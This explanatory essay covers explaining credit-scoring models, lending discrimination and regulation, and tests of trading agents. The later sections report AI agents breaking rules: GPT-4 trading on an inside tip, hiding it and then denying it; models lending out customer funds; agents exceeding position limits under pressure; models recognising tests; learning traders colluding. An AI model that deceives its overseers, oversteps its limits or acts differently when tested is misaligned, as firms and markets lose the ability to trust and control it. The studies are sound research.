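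Under the conditional version, revealing her postcode first gives away her income, so the expected score rises by 40 at once and income adds nothing afterwards. In the other order income gets the 40. The average is 20 each, although the model never uses the postcode. The same arithmetic for the postcode-only model completes the table:

| Model | Version | Points for income | Points for postcode |
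|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only income | Marginal | 40 | 0 |
| Uses only income | Conditional | 20 | 20 |
| Uses only postcode | Marginal | 0 | 40 |
| Uses only postcode | Conditional | 20 | 20 |

The conditional version gives the same answer for both models. A lender using it to explain decisions could tell a customer that her postcode counted against her when it didn't. Worse, a lender with the postcode model could list income as an equal cause and never learn that it was redlining.

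The marginal version describes the model correctly here, but it relies on scoring imaginary people, such as low earners in the richest postcode. The training data contain no such people, so training did not constrain how the model scores them. A more complicated model could give them erratic scores, which would affect the reasons given.

Researchers disagree about which version to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend the marginal version for almost everything because the conditional version confuses association with causation, while Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management because the marginal version relies on imaginary people. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes some use for crediting features that the model ignores, since it can reveal that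 a permitted feature is standing in for a forbidden one.

The choice between the marginal and conditional versions should probably depend on what the lender wants to know. An applicant asking why the bank refused her needs to know what the model used, so the marginal version suits her question better. A compliance officer who wonders whether income is acting as a proxy for neighbourhood can learn something from the conditional version. But a lender that has both can also pick whichever gives the more comfortable reason, and the applicant has no way to know.

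### How reliable the reasons are

A lender that has chosen one version of the Shapley value still has to calculate it. An exact calculation covers every group of features, and twenty features form more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the values from samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much the samples matter. They used SHAP, the most familiar software for this, to explain each prediction from a set of trained models, including some for credit, five times. They kept the model and the applicant the same and mainly varied the set of 100 other people whose values filled in missing features.

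With one neural network, the leading reason differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs on a public dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features. A better sampling method reduced this to 32%. On a smaller German dataset, the usual leading reason stayed first about 96% of the time, so the problem varies widely. It sometimes persisted even when the model was confident. A standard measure of how far the features' contributions had moved showed almost no change, because small movements were enough to reorder the reasons. Applicants receive only a short list of reasons, so the order determines which ones they are told.

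Lenders can remove this randomness by comparing every applicant with a fixed reference and grouping the features. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses six groups, so an exact answer takes only 64 runs of the model for each reference. Even with an exact answer, according to the paper, an applicant whose highest-ranked group is "revolving credit" doesn't know whether her balance was too high or her limit too low, and the lender must still justify its choice of reference.

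The choice of reference applicant can change the reasons given for a refusal. Suppose a rejected applicant has made three recent applications for credit. The typical person who only just qualifies has also made three, while the best customers have made none. Her applications look like a cause of the refusal if she is compared with the best customers, but not if she is compared with someone who just qualified. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference near the approval line, since a rejected applicant wants to know where she fell short of approval. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure, which allows such a reference but uses a stronger profile in its own illustration.

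An exact calculation of each factor's contribution can still leave out the reason most useful to the applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally between credit history and card use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and credit applications. Yet correcting the card-use figure alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's card use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

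Ranking reasons by the effect of fixing each one alone can also miss some of them. If a model applies a penalty when either of two features is bad, and both are bad for an applicant, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear on the list.

*Managing explanations* (2025), from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), similarly describes explanation methods in general as useful but sometimes inaccurate, unstable or misleading. *Project Noor* (2025) describes a prototype that another part of the BIS is developing with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA, which supervisors could use to check how transparent, fair and robust a bank's models are. As of August 2025 the project was still under way and had published no results, so it doesn't yet show that supervisors can explain a model that the bank itself can't.

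### Evidence of unequal treatment

Some of the best evidence on discrimination comes from studying what lenders did, without relying on the reasons they gave. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace, 2022) examines American mortgages on which government-backed companies bear the risk of default. The companies charge for that risk according to the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Two borrowers in the same band on both measures should therefore pose the same credit risk to the lender, but Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than others in their band. Across these and government-insured mortgages, the differences cost them more than $450 million a year.

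Financial technology firms, which rely heavily on automated decisions, had about the same gap as other lenders on the first kind of mortgage and a smaller one on government-insured loans. So automation reduced unequal pricing in one part of the market but didn't end it. The remaining gap plausibly exists because pricing software identifies the borrowers least likely to shop around and charges them more.

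A model can also widen racial gaps without using race or a proxy for it. Fuster and colleagues, in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), predicted defaults on US mortgages with a traditional model and with machine learning. The machine-learning model was more accurate, but it was less likely to lower the estimated risk of Black and Hispanic borrowers than that of others. Most of the change came from the model's greater flexibility in fitting the relationship between ordinary features and default. Because little came from inferring race from other data, removing proxies would leave most of the effect in place.

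People with short credit histories, or "thin files", face a further problem because their scores are less precise. Three researchers at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander simulated the effects in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026). Their simulation has 200 credit components and two equally creditworthy groups of applicants. The uncertainty in each estimate is 0.65 for the thin-file group and 0.30 for the other. Each component lowers an applicant's score by the uncertainty multiplied by a caution factor. With a factor of 0.3, thin-file applicants lose about 0.20 and the others 0.09.

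Each component's fairness check requires that applicants with the same adjusted score get the same decision. As the components respond to a shared signal about losses, they all become more cautious, and the gap in approval rates rises from 5 percentage points to 41 even though every component still passes its own check. The gap stays at about 5 points when a monitor tracks it across the whole system and restricts the most cautious components.

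This shows only that the effect is possible, as its designers acknowledge. They made caution rise at nearly every step, so the widening is largely built in, and their monitor could see the true gap without delay. A single model with the same rule would also disadvantage thin-file applicants, so most of the effect doesn't depend on having many systems. The useful result is that the check covers only whether the bank treats equal scores equally. A bank could therefore pass it on every component for years even if the scores weren't equally good.

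In 2019, customers complained that Goldman Sachs's Apple Card gave women much lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, and that men and women with similar credit records had similar results. Many couples had assumed that sharing their finances would give them the same credit standing. The department criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. Customers had suspected bias partly because nobody could tell them how their limits had been set.

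In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with Massachusetts. The state's attorney general alleged that the firm's underwriting used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the firm had not tested its models for such effects. She also alleged that Earnest trained a model on discretionary decisions by its own staff. A model trained that way learns to predict whom the staff would approve rather than who will repay. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

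### What a lender must tell the applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, have long required an American lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The lender must give the actual reasons for its decision, though as Shanklin and colleagues note, it needn't explain how each one counted against her.

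The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular in 2022 on how the duty to give accurate reasons for refusing credit applies to complex algorithms, and a second on whether lenders using AI could rely on a standard checklist of reasons. It withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that several such items on AI and refusals were withdrawn at the same time. The duty remains in force, so a lender with an opaque model must still give accurate reasons, but it has less official guidance on what counts as accurate.

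A second change may matter more. On 21 July 2026, Regulation B dropped the "effects test", which could make a lender liable for a neutral policy that hurt a protected group without a good business reason (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Civil rights and community groups are challenging the change in court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Lenders can still face similar liability under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws (Mondaq, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*).

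An examiner can apply an effects test without inspecting the model, by comparing who gets approved. Without that test, a case under the federal credit law depends more on showing that the lender treated people differently or used a proxy. Someone then has to establish what the model relied on, and two standard methods for doing so can give different results. The rule change therefore increases reliance on explanations of the model while evidence of their weaknesses is accumulating.

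Colorado is taking another route by requiring banks, from 1 January 2027, to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show applicants all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The applicant whose card-use figure was wrong could then find the error even if the bank never listed that figure among its reasons for refusing her.

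In the European Union the duty comes mainly from data protection law, and two rulings of the Court of Justice have extended it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This closed a gap that let the bureau deny making any decision while the bank could say it didn't know how the score worked.

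The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the firm had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

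The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how different data would have changed the result. A bank could write, "If your income had been £31,000 instead of £24,000, we would have approved the loan." It can check that sentence by running the model once, without having to divide points among features. But dozens of such sentences may be true for one applicant, and the bank chooses which to send.

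The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### The case for a simpler model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should avoid most of this trouble by not using opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that an explanation produced afterwards must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, the bank could use the explanation instead. In a simple scorecard, each feature adds or subtracts a visible number of points, and the reasons for a refusal are the features that lost the applicant the most points. When the credit-scoring company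 FICO held a competition in 2018 to explain opaque models, Rudin's team entered a transparent model and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque ones.

One good result on one dataset isn't conclusive, and small differences in accuracy are worth money. If a bank makes 100,000 loans a year and loses £6,000 on each default, cutting the default rate from 3.0% to 2.8% saves £1.2 million a year. Some applicants gain too, because a more accurate model approves people a cruder one would have rejected. The BIS's Financial Stability Institute accepts that regulators may need to trade some explainability for performance, provided there are safeguards. CDBF, a Swiss commentary on banking law, points out that existing rules would in effect prohibit the most advanced models if they were strictly applied.

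However, the accuracy argument for opaque models is weaker than it looks, because banks usually measure accuracy on people they have already approved. A flexible model may score higher on this group by fitting patterns that don't hold among people the bank used to reject, and those are the people it will have to make new decisions about. *Fighting Sampling Bias* counts the ability to extrapolate as an advantage of logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. A bank that claims its opaque model is worth the trouble ought to show the gain on a random sample of applicants, including some it would normally reject.

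A simple model can still have a bad label or learn from a biased sample. It can also be underspecified. When income and postcode always move together, a scorecard can divide the points between them in different ways and fit the data equally well. But the postcode would have its own line on the scorecard, so a compliance officer could see it, remove it and measure how much accuracy the bank lost.

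## When a trading agent breaks the rules it was given

A trading agent chooses its own actions, whereas a credit model produces a score and leaves the decision to the bank. A bank that uses a trading agent therefore has to decide how to keep it from taking forbidden actions. The bank can write a rule into the agent's instructions, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when it breaks the rule, or use separate software to block orders that break the rule.

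### Instructions, penalties and blocks

Written instructions can express almost any rule, including ones that nobody can measure, such as "don't mislead the client". But the agent reads them alongside everything else in its input, such as a profit target or a worried email from a manager. Only testing can show the bank how often the agent follows the rule when other inputs conflict with it.

A system that only maximises expected profit treats a fine as a cost, so it breaks a rule whenever the gain exceeds the expected fine. Suppose an illegal trade gains $1 million, the chance of detection is 2% and the fine is $20 million. The expected fine is 2% × $20 million, or $0.4 million, so the system makes the trade. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $50 million or, with the fine still at $20 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 5%.

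A system that learns by trial and error may not even respond to the true expected fine. At a 2% detection rate, it has a 55% chance of making 30 illegal trades without being fined, and until the first fine it learns only that such trades are profitable. Developers can penalise every violation that their software recognises in training, but software that can recognise a violation in a simulator can often block the same violation in the market. Penalties would therefore be most useful for violations that software has trouble recognising, which are also the hardest to penalise.

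*Business Arena* (2026) tested fines on language models running businesses in a simulated marketplace. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalised violations, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines for trading without the required approvals. The models that broke the rules most tended to be worse at business, so they probably weren't shrewdly weighing the fines against the gains.

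Software that blocks forbidden actions is firmer, but it enforces only the rules it checks. In *EAIR* (2026), teams of AI agents were allowed to spend up to $40 a quarter in total, and each agent could approve payments of up to $20 on its own. The teams exceeded the total in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those runs every payment that contributed to the overspending was individually permitted. A block on single payments above $20 would not have prevented the overspending in any of those 47 runs.

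Some rules are also hard to put into code. Software can reject every order for shares on a restricted list, but it can't detect that an ordinary-looking order is based on an illegal tip. It can block that order only if someone already knows about the tip and has added the company to the list.

### GPT-4 and the merger tip

The best-known experiment on this problem used a model that is now several generations old. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, told OpenAI's GPT-4 to act as "Alpha", which managed a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. It could get market data, message colleagues and trade shares, and it had to explain its trades to a manager called Amy. It received one email about the firm's struggles and another with advance news of a merger.

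*An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) describes a version that Apollo showed at the UK's AI summit in November 2023. A message warned that management wouldn't be happy to discover a trade based on the tip, and GPT-4 at first decided that trading was too risky. After further messages about the danger to the firm, it bought the shares. It then told Amy that it had relied on market information and internal discussion.

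The researchers sampled 300 responses, and *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?* summarises the results. GPT-4 bought the shares about 75% of the time, and in about 78% of those cases it didn't disclose the tip. When the researchers asked after these misleading reports whether it had known about the merger, it said no about 88% of the time. About half of all runs therefore included an illegal trade, a misleading report and a denial.

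The researchers also changed the instructions and the amount of pressure:

| Version | Bought the shares | Hid the tip, among runs that bought |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 78% |
| No email about the firm's poor results | 10% | 61% |
| Instructions discouraging illegal trades | 8% | 95% |
| No pressure | 0% | – |

The 95% applies to far fewer trades. The discouraging instructions cut hidden illegal trades from about 58% of all runs to about 8%. That is a large reduction, but a bank could hardly accept an agent that still breaks the law that often.

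This was a single scenario, and the researchers had written much of the story. The prompt included reasons for Alpha's earlier actions, including a note that insider trading could be profitable but would put the firm at risk if caught. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind consider it unclear whether GPT-4 was deceiving anyone or playing a deceptive character as instructed.

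Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, repeated the reporting stage on two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, measuring how strongly each favoured hiding the tip rather than how often it would trade. When Amy didn't already know about the tip, Gemma's preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points higher and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This suggests that the chance to mislead her was part of the cause, although the effect nearly vanished when the question was worded negatively. Explicitly giving the models the tactic of concealment, rather than only a motive, raised the preference by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that such experiments can't show that the deceptive aim originated in the model.

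A compliance department doesn't need to settle whose aim it was, since the order would have reached the market either way. But the objection does limit how far the 75% figure applies to a real trading desk. In their 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre, Danielsson and Uthemann cite the experiment as evidence that the risks of AI "are not theoretical". The experiment is evidence that a language model can behave this way, but it gives little indication of how often a current one would.

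### Customer money in twelve models

*Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at the Bank of Italy, tested many more models on a different crime. Its scenario is based on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A language model plays the chief executive of a firm that holds customers' money and may use it only to fill their orders. The firm's trading division can't repay a loan due the next day, and the division's head asks to borrow customer funds. The firm will close if the loan isn't repaid. The model can refuse, lend half the amount or lend all of it, and lending any of it counts as misuse.

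The twelve models came out between November 2022 and January 2025. Each was run through the basic scenario 500 times. OpenAI's o1-preview misused the money in 10% of runs, GPT-4 Turbo in 41% and GPT-4o in nearly all. Nine of the twelve models did so in at least 75% of runs. Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge were no less likely to misuse the money.

The researchers then varied seven features of the scenario. Models were less likely to misuse funds when the scenario had a risk-averse chief executive, a lower expected profit or a regulated industry. The possibility of an internal audit reduced misuse only for o1-preview. Most models apparently took an audit as a check on profits. o3-mini misused funds more often when the prompt mentioned strong governance.

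Many of the models didn't consistently recognise the loan as illegal or unethical, and treated the breach of trust as another business risk. Some of the misuse may therefore reflect ignorance of the law. The scenario also encouraged misuse, because the prompt set the goal of maximising revenue over the life of the firm and offered only three choices, which didn't include alternatives such as calling a lawyer or finding another lender.

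### Newer models and unreachable targets

In tests, how often newer models break rules depends heavily on the situation. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, on tasks such as managing a portfolio with a limit on position size. None of the models exceeded the limit when a user explicitly asked them to. When they had no such request, only a return target, two models exceeded it in more than 90% of their trades and two others in more than 30%. A return target, unlike a request to break the limit, doesn't draw attention to the limit.

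In a longer test, each model managed a portfolio for 30 rounds, and the target rose after every ten. No model broke the limit in the first ten rounds. The target then rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%. In matching runs where the target stayed the same, the violation rate remained at zero.

GPT-5.4's violation rate went from zero to 100%. GLM-5's eventually did too, although it had the lowest overall rate in the one-off tests, at 8.5%. A bank that approved GLM-5 based on those tests would have had no warning, and a monitor designed to detect a gradual rise in violations would have caught the change too late.

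The same models could be much stricter about another rule. In a task where the cost target eventually required paying less than the legal minimum wage, GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did so, but the other five models did. This may be because a minimum wage is more familiar as a law, while a position limit can look like one more number in the task.

*CoffeeBench* (2026) is consistent with this account of pressure. Its agents, which ran simulated coffee businesses, committed no observed misconduct when they maximised income without a fixed target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives a model the same task twice, once with an order to achieve a result and once with only an incentive to do so. Violations in the second version are harder to explain as obedience. A bank could also use this method to test how its agent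 responds to different kinds of pressure.

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable. Each model was given market rules in its instructions, such as a ban on trading after a large price move, and was told to be either conservative or aggressive. Software checked every order before executing it.

| Model | Orders blocked | When conservative | When aggressive | Sessions with no orders |
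|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 3.2% | 14.6% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 9.2% | 13.7% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 9.0% | 28.8% | 17.2% |

Astra's rate is low partly because a session with no orders counted as zero violations. In sessions where it did trade, the software blocked about 15% of its orders on average, compared with about 13% for Claude Fable. Some blocked orders, especially Kimi's, failed for ordinary reasons such as a lack of cash. The models also lacked some of the figures they needed to check their orders, but when the researchers supplied these, the rates were still 7.8% for Astra and 12.3% for Claude Fable.

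These tests show that models, including recent ones, still break written rules fairly often in simulations. None of the tests repeats the full insider-trading scenario on a leading 2026 model, so they provide no current figure to compare with GPT-4's 75%.

### Contests with real money

In the autumn of 2025, the startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks in a contest called Alpha Arena. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. The other four lost at least 40% of their money, and GPT-5 came last with $4,126, a loss of 59%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%.

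In a later round, eight models traded US technology stocks in four separate contests. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the models together lost about a third of their capital and that only six of the 32 results showed a profit. The models behaved very differently under identical instructions. In one contest, Qwen made 1,418 trades, while Grok 4.20 made 158 and had the best result of the whole round. Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini would bet on falling ones.

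A model's apparent trading style may not last. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* credits Qwen's win in the first contest to its restraint in trading, but Qwen made 1,418 trades in the later round. A bank that replaces one model with another, or with a newer version, could therefore get quite different trading from the same written mandate.

These contests are weak evidence of how well the models trade. Two weeks is short enough for luck to decide the ranking, and the models lacked the research and fast execution available at a large fund. The models differed widely across the contests, but their ranking changed. DeepSeek made money in the first Alpha Arena but had substantial losses in HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, a six-week test in live currency markets. MiniMax and Claude also had substantial losses in that test, while Qwen, Kimi and Seed had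 the strongest returns.

The models appear to have lost money because they pursued the intended goal incompetently. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Benzinga that language models don't handle numerical time series very well, and the models had no other data to work with. Nothing in these reports suggests that they were pursuing anything other than profit.

Simulations can help distinguish incompetence from misalignment by changing the incentive while keeping the task the same. The portfolio managers in Ling and colleagues' experiment could stay within the position limit, and did so until breaking it became the only way to reach the target. Their violations served the target at the expense of the bank's objective, which is misalignment. By contrast, Luo and colleagues describe an older DeepSeek model that tried to sell a share at a price 15.4% higher, even though its own output had identified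 that rise as far beyond the 10% limit. Its output also described the order as complying with every rule. The software blocked the sale, so the model gained nothing. It seems to have failed to apply the rule to its own order.

A bank will usually notice incompetence sooner than misalignment, because incompetence shows up in the trading results. Misalignment can improve those results for a while, so an agent that ignores its position limit may look like the best trader on the desk. More capable models should make fewer mistakes through incompetence, but GPT-5.4's record with the unreachable target suggests that capability alone won't remove misalignment.

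### Profiting from a market crisis

A profitable agent could also harm the market. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) suggests that advanced trading models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely. It also suggests that models might collude. The Bank described this as a scenario and said that autonomous AI trading models didn't yet appear to be widely used.

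Suppose a trading agent is scored only on profit and holds options that will pay $3 million if a share falls by 10% today. If it can cause that fall by selling shares at a loss of $1 million, it gains $2 million by doing so. Its score doesn't include the losses to everyone else who needs to sell that day.

Learning to do this is harder. A system trained on recorded prices can't learn that its own sales push prices down, because the recorded prices stay the same whatever it does. It would have to train in a simulator where its orders move prices, or keep learning in a live market that its firm is large enough to move. A language-model agent might learn more easily, since its training text probably includes accounts of market manipulation.

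The nearest evidence is a simulation, cited in *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), in which a trader trained by reinforcement learning discovered spoofing. That makes part of the Bank's scenario credible, because it means a learning system can discover that misleading other traders is profitable. But spoofing moves one price briefly, which is far from causing stress across a market. The scenario is a good reason to test learning systems in simulators where their orders affect prices, but it isn't evidence that any trading system has behaved this way.

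### Agents that recognise a test

Nearly all the evidence on rule-breaking comes from simulations, and some models behave differently when they detect one. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from a widely used honesty test looked like ones they would meet in real use. The larger and newer models mostly answered that they didn't. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that an AI safety researcher had. The questions themselves may have prompted these answers, so the results don't show that the models detect every test without being asked.

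A model that recognises a test could break rules either less or more often than it would at work. It might behave better because it expects scrutiny. If it recognises 90% of simulations and never breaks a rule in those, an overall violation rate of 1% means that it breaks rules in 10% of the simulations it takes for real. That 10% is probably the better guide to its behaviour at work. But a model might also treat the scenario as fiction and break rules because the story seems to call for it, in which case the measured rate is too high. The GPT-4 experiment may have overstated the violation rate for this second reason.

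A bank can get better evidence from the agent's real work than from staged tests. If separate software blocks forbidden orders, its log records which ones the agent tried to place. The log won't include violations the software can't recognise, such as a trade based on an inside tip.

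## What happens when many learning systems trade with one another

Systems that are each under control can together cause the market-wide trouble that the FPC fears. Rival trading systems might learn to compete less aggressively, as members of a cartel do. Or many systems might withdraw their money at the same moment and bring down a bank that could have survived. Software that blocks forbidden orders can't prevent either outcome if every order is permitted.

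### When it pays to hold back

Two trading firms might both know that an asset is worth more than its price. If both buy heavily, they push the price up and leave themselves little profit. Both would earn more by buying modestly, because the price would rise less. But each firm would earn the most by buying heavily while the other buys modestly.

Say each firm earns 10 a day when both hold back and 6 when both trade aggressively, while a firm that trades aggressively against a restrained rival earns 15. Firms that met only once would both trade aggressively. If they meet every day, a firm that takes the 15 can expect its rival to retaliate, which leaves it with 6 a day from then on. Its choice depends on its patience, δ, which is what £1 of tomorrow's profit is worth to it today. Holding back for ever is worth 10 / (1 − δ), while taking the 15 is worth 15 + 6δ / (1 − δ). Holding back is at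 least as good when

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

With these profits, δ must be at least (15 − 10) / (15 − 6), or about 0.56.

Firms that trade many times a day easily meet this condition, because a profit a few seconds from now is worth almost as much as a profit now. They have more trouble spotting a cheat, because in an anonymous market a firm sees only the price, which everyone's orders move, and not what its rival did. People who want to collude usually solve this problem by talking to each other, and competition authorities look for evidence that they talked.

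### A learner that knows nothing about its rivals

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading systems could collude without communicating. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for every situation it can recognise and a column for every action it can take. The entry Q(s, x) is its estimate of the total profit, now and later, from taking action x in situation s. After each trade it updates one entry:

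new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, x′)]

Here π is the profit the learner has just made, and s′ is the situation it now faces. The highest entry in the row for s′, written max Q(s′, x′), is the current estimate of the most the learner can earn from there. Multiplying this by δ, the patience parameter, discounts those earnings because they come later. The expression in square brackets is a new estimate of what the action was worth, and α sets how far it moves the old one.

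Dou and colleagues set α at 0.01 and δ at 0.95. Suppose the old entry is 100, the profit is 7 and the best entry in the next row is 110. The fresh estimate is then 7 + 0.95 × 110, or 111.5, and the new entry is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 111.5, or about 100.1. Because one trade barely changes the table, the learner needs a great many trades.

The learner usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it sometimes tries one at random, less often as training goes on. The formula does not refer to rivals, so the learner can detect any effect of another firm's behaviour only through its own profits and the situations that follow.

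### Two learners in a simulated market

In the main experiments, two of these learners trade a new asset each period, such as an option about to expire, and both know exactly what it will be worth. A noise trader buys or sells at random. Another group of investors ignores news about the asset, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the combined orders of the learners and the noise trader, and sets a price that keeps its inventory and its pricing errors small.

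Each learner takes as input the asset's current value, the last asset's value and the last price. With ten possible values, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, its table has 46,500 entries.

If the price moves in proportion to total orders, profits from deviating, colluding and competing in such a market are in the ratio 81 to 72 to 64. The patience condition then requires a value of at least 9/17, or about 0.53, and the learners' value is 0.95. A perfect cartel of two would earn 12.5% more than two competitors. Dou and colleagues measure collusion on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the cartel's. When there was little random trading, their learners averaged about 0.75, with profits about 10% above the competitive level.

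The two learners reached this behaviour in stages. Early on, aggressive trading is profitable against a rival that is acting at random, so both learners come to favour it. As random trials become rarer, the learners mostly face each other's aggressive trading, so profits fall, and the entries for aggressive trading fall with them. Modest trading eventually has the higher entry in situations where the last price move was mild. When both learners trade modestly, the next price move is also mild, so they keep trading modestly, and the good profits raise that entry further. After a large price move, aggressive trading still has the highest entry. This acts as a threat against cheating, because a firm that cheated would cause a large price move.

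To check this, the researchers disturbed the price with an artificial order. An order 0.25% the size of a learner's usual order got no reaction. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% each set off a similar burst of aggressive trading, which was much weaker a period later. The similar response to such different shocks suggests that the burst is triggered once a shock is large enough. When the researchers hid the previous price from the learners, the extra profit disappeared.

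The learners also made extra profits when random trading was heavy, although they could then infer almost nothing about each other from the price. This happened because of a fault in how they learned. The noise trader's random orders affect the profit on a large order more than the profit on a small one. If a large order happens to lose badly, the learner lowers its estimate of that order's profit and stops using it, so the estimate stays too low. If the order happens to do very well, the estimate becomes too high, but the learner keeps using the order and the estimate corrects itself. The learner therefore gradually gives up large orders that would have been profitable. Because both learners do this, they both trade less aggressively and earn more.

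When Dou and colleagues forced one learner to trade aggressively for a single period in the noisy market, it earned more and the other lost money, but neither changed its behaviour afterwards. They call this route "artificial stupidity" and the route that works by threat "artificial intelligence".

In the calm market, each learner earned about 54 on average, at the expense of the investors who ignored news. Each earned about the same in the noisy market, where 88 of their combined 108 came from those investors and 20 from the noise trader. Whether collusion arose through threats or through the learning fault, more of it made prices less informative and the market less liquid. Adding competitors, up to nine, generally weakened collusion. Limiting the learners' memory might prevent the threats, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could worsen the learning fault.

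### From the simulation to a real market

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", asking, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" He has a point about the law, since Dou and colleagues say that existing antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent and would largely miss what their learners did. But the other investors lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called. Brown's objection is stronger against the noisy market, where the learners don't punish one another. Dou and colleagues accept that this second route might not count as collusion in the terms of earlier research on pricing algorithms. Xavier Lambin, in a working paper they cite, attributes some seeming collusion to algorithms experimenting at the same time.

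The learners are also extremely slow, taking between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. With an option that expired every trading day, 20 million periods would take about 79,000 years. Even if a period passed every second the US stock market was open, the fastest learners would need more than three years, during which the rivals, the noise and the range of asset values would have to stay the same. Real markets change far sooner, and high profits attract new traders.

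Dou and colleagues reply that firms often train trading systems in simulators before using them. That gets around the slow learning, but it differs from the experiment, in which the two learners adapted to each other throughout. A firm's simulator contains only the firm's own guess about its rivals, so two systems trained separately would start trading with no shared history of mild price moves and modest orders. They would be more likely to keep their orders modest if both firms bought the system from one vendor, or if each firm had trained its system against copies of that system.

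It is less clear that more capable learners would collude less. Giving the learners a longer memory strengthened the threats, and the results held when the market maker was also a learning system. But a more capable rival could end collusion by the second route, by trading aggressively in the noisy market and taking the profit without retaliation. Dou and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and want to see it repeated with modern deep learning in simulators fitted to real data. The experiment shows that simple learners can reach collusive profits on their own, but until someone repeats it that way, it provides little evidence of how often trading firms' systems do.

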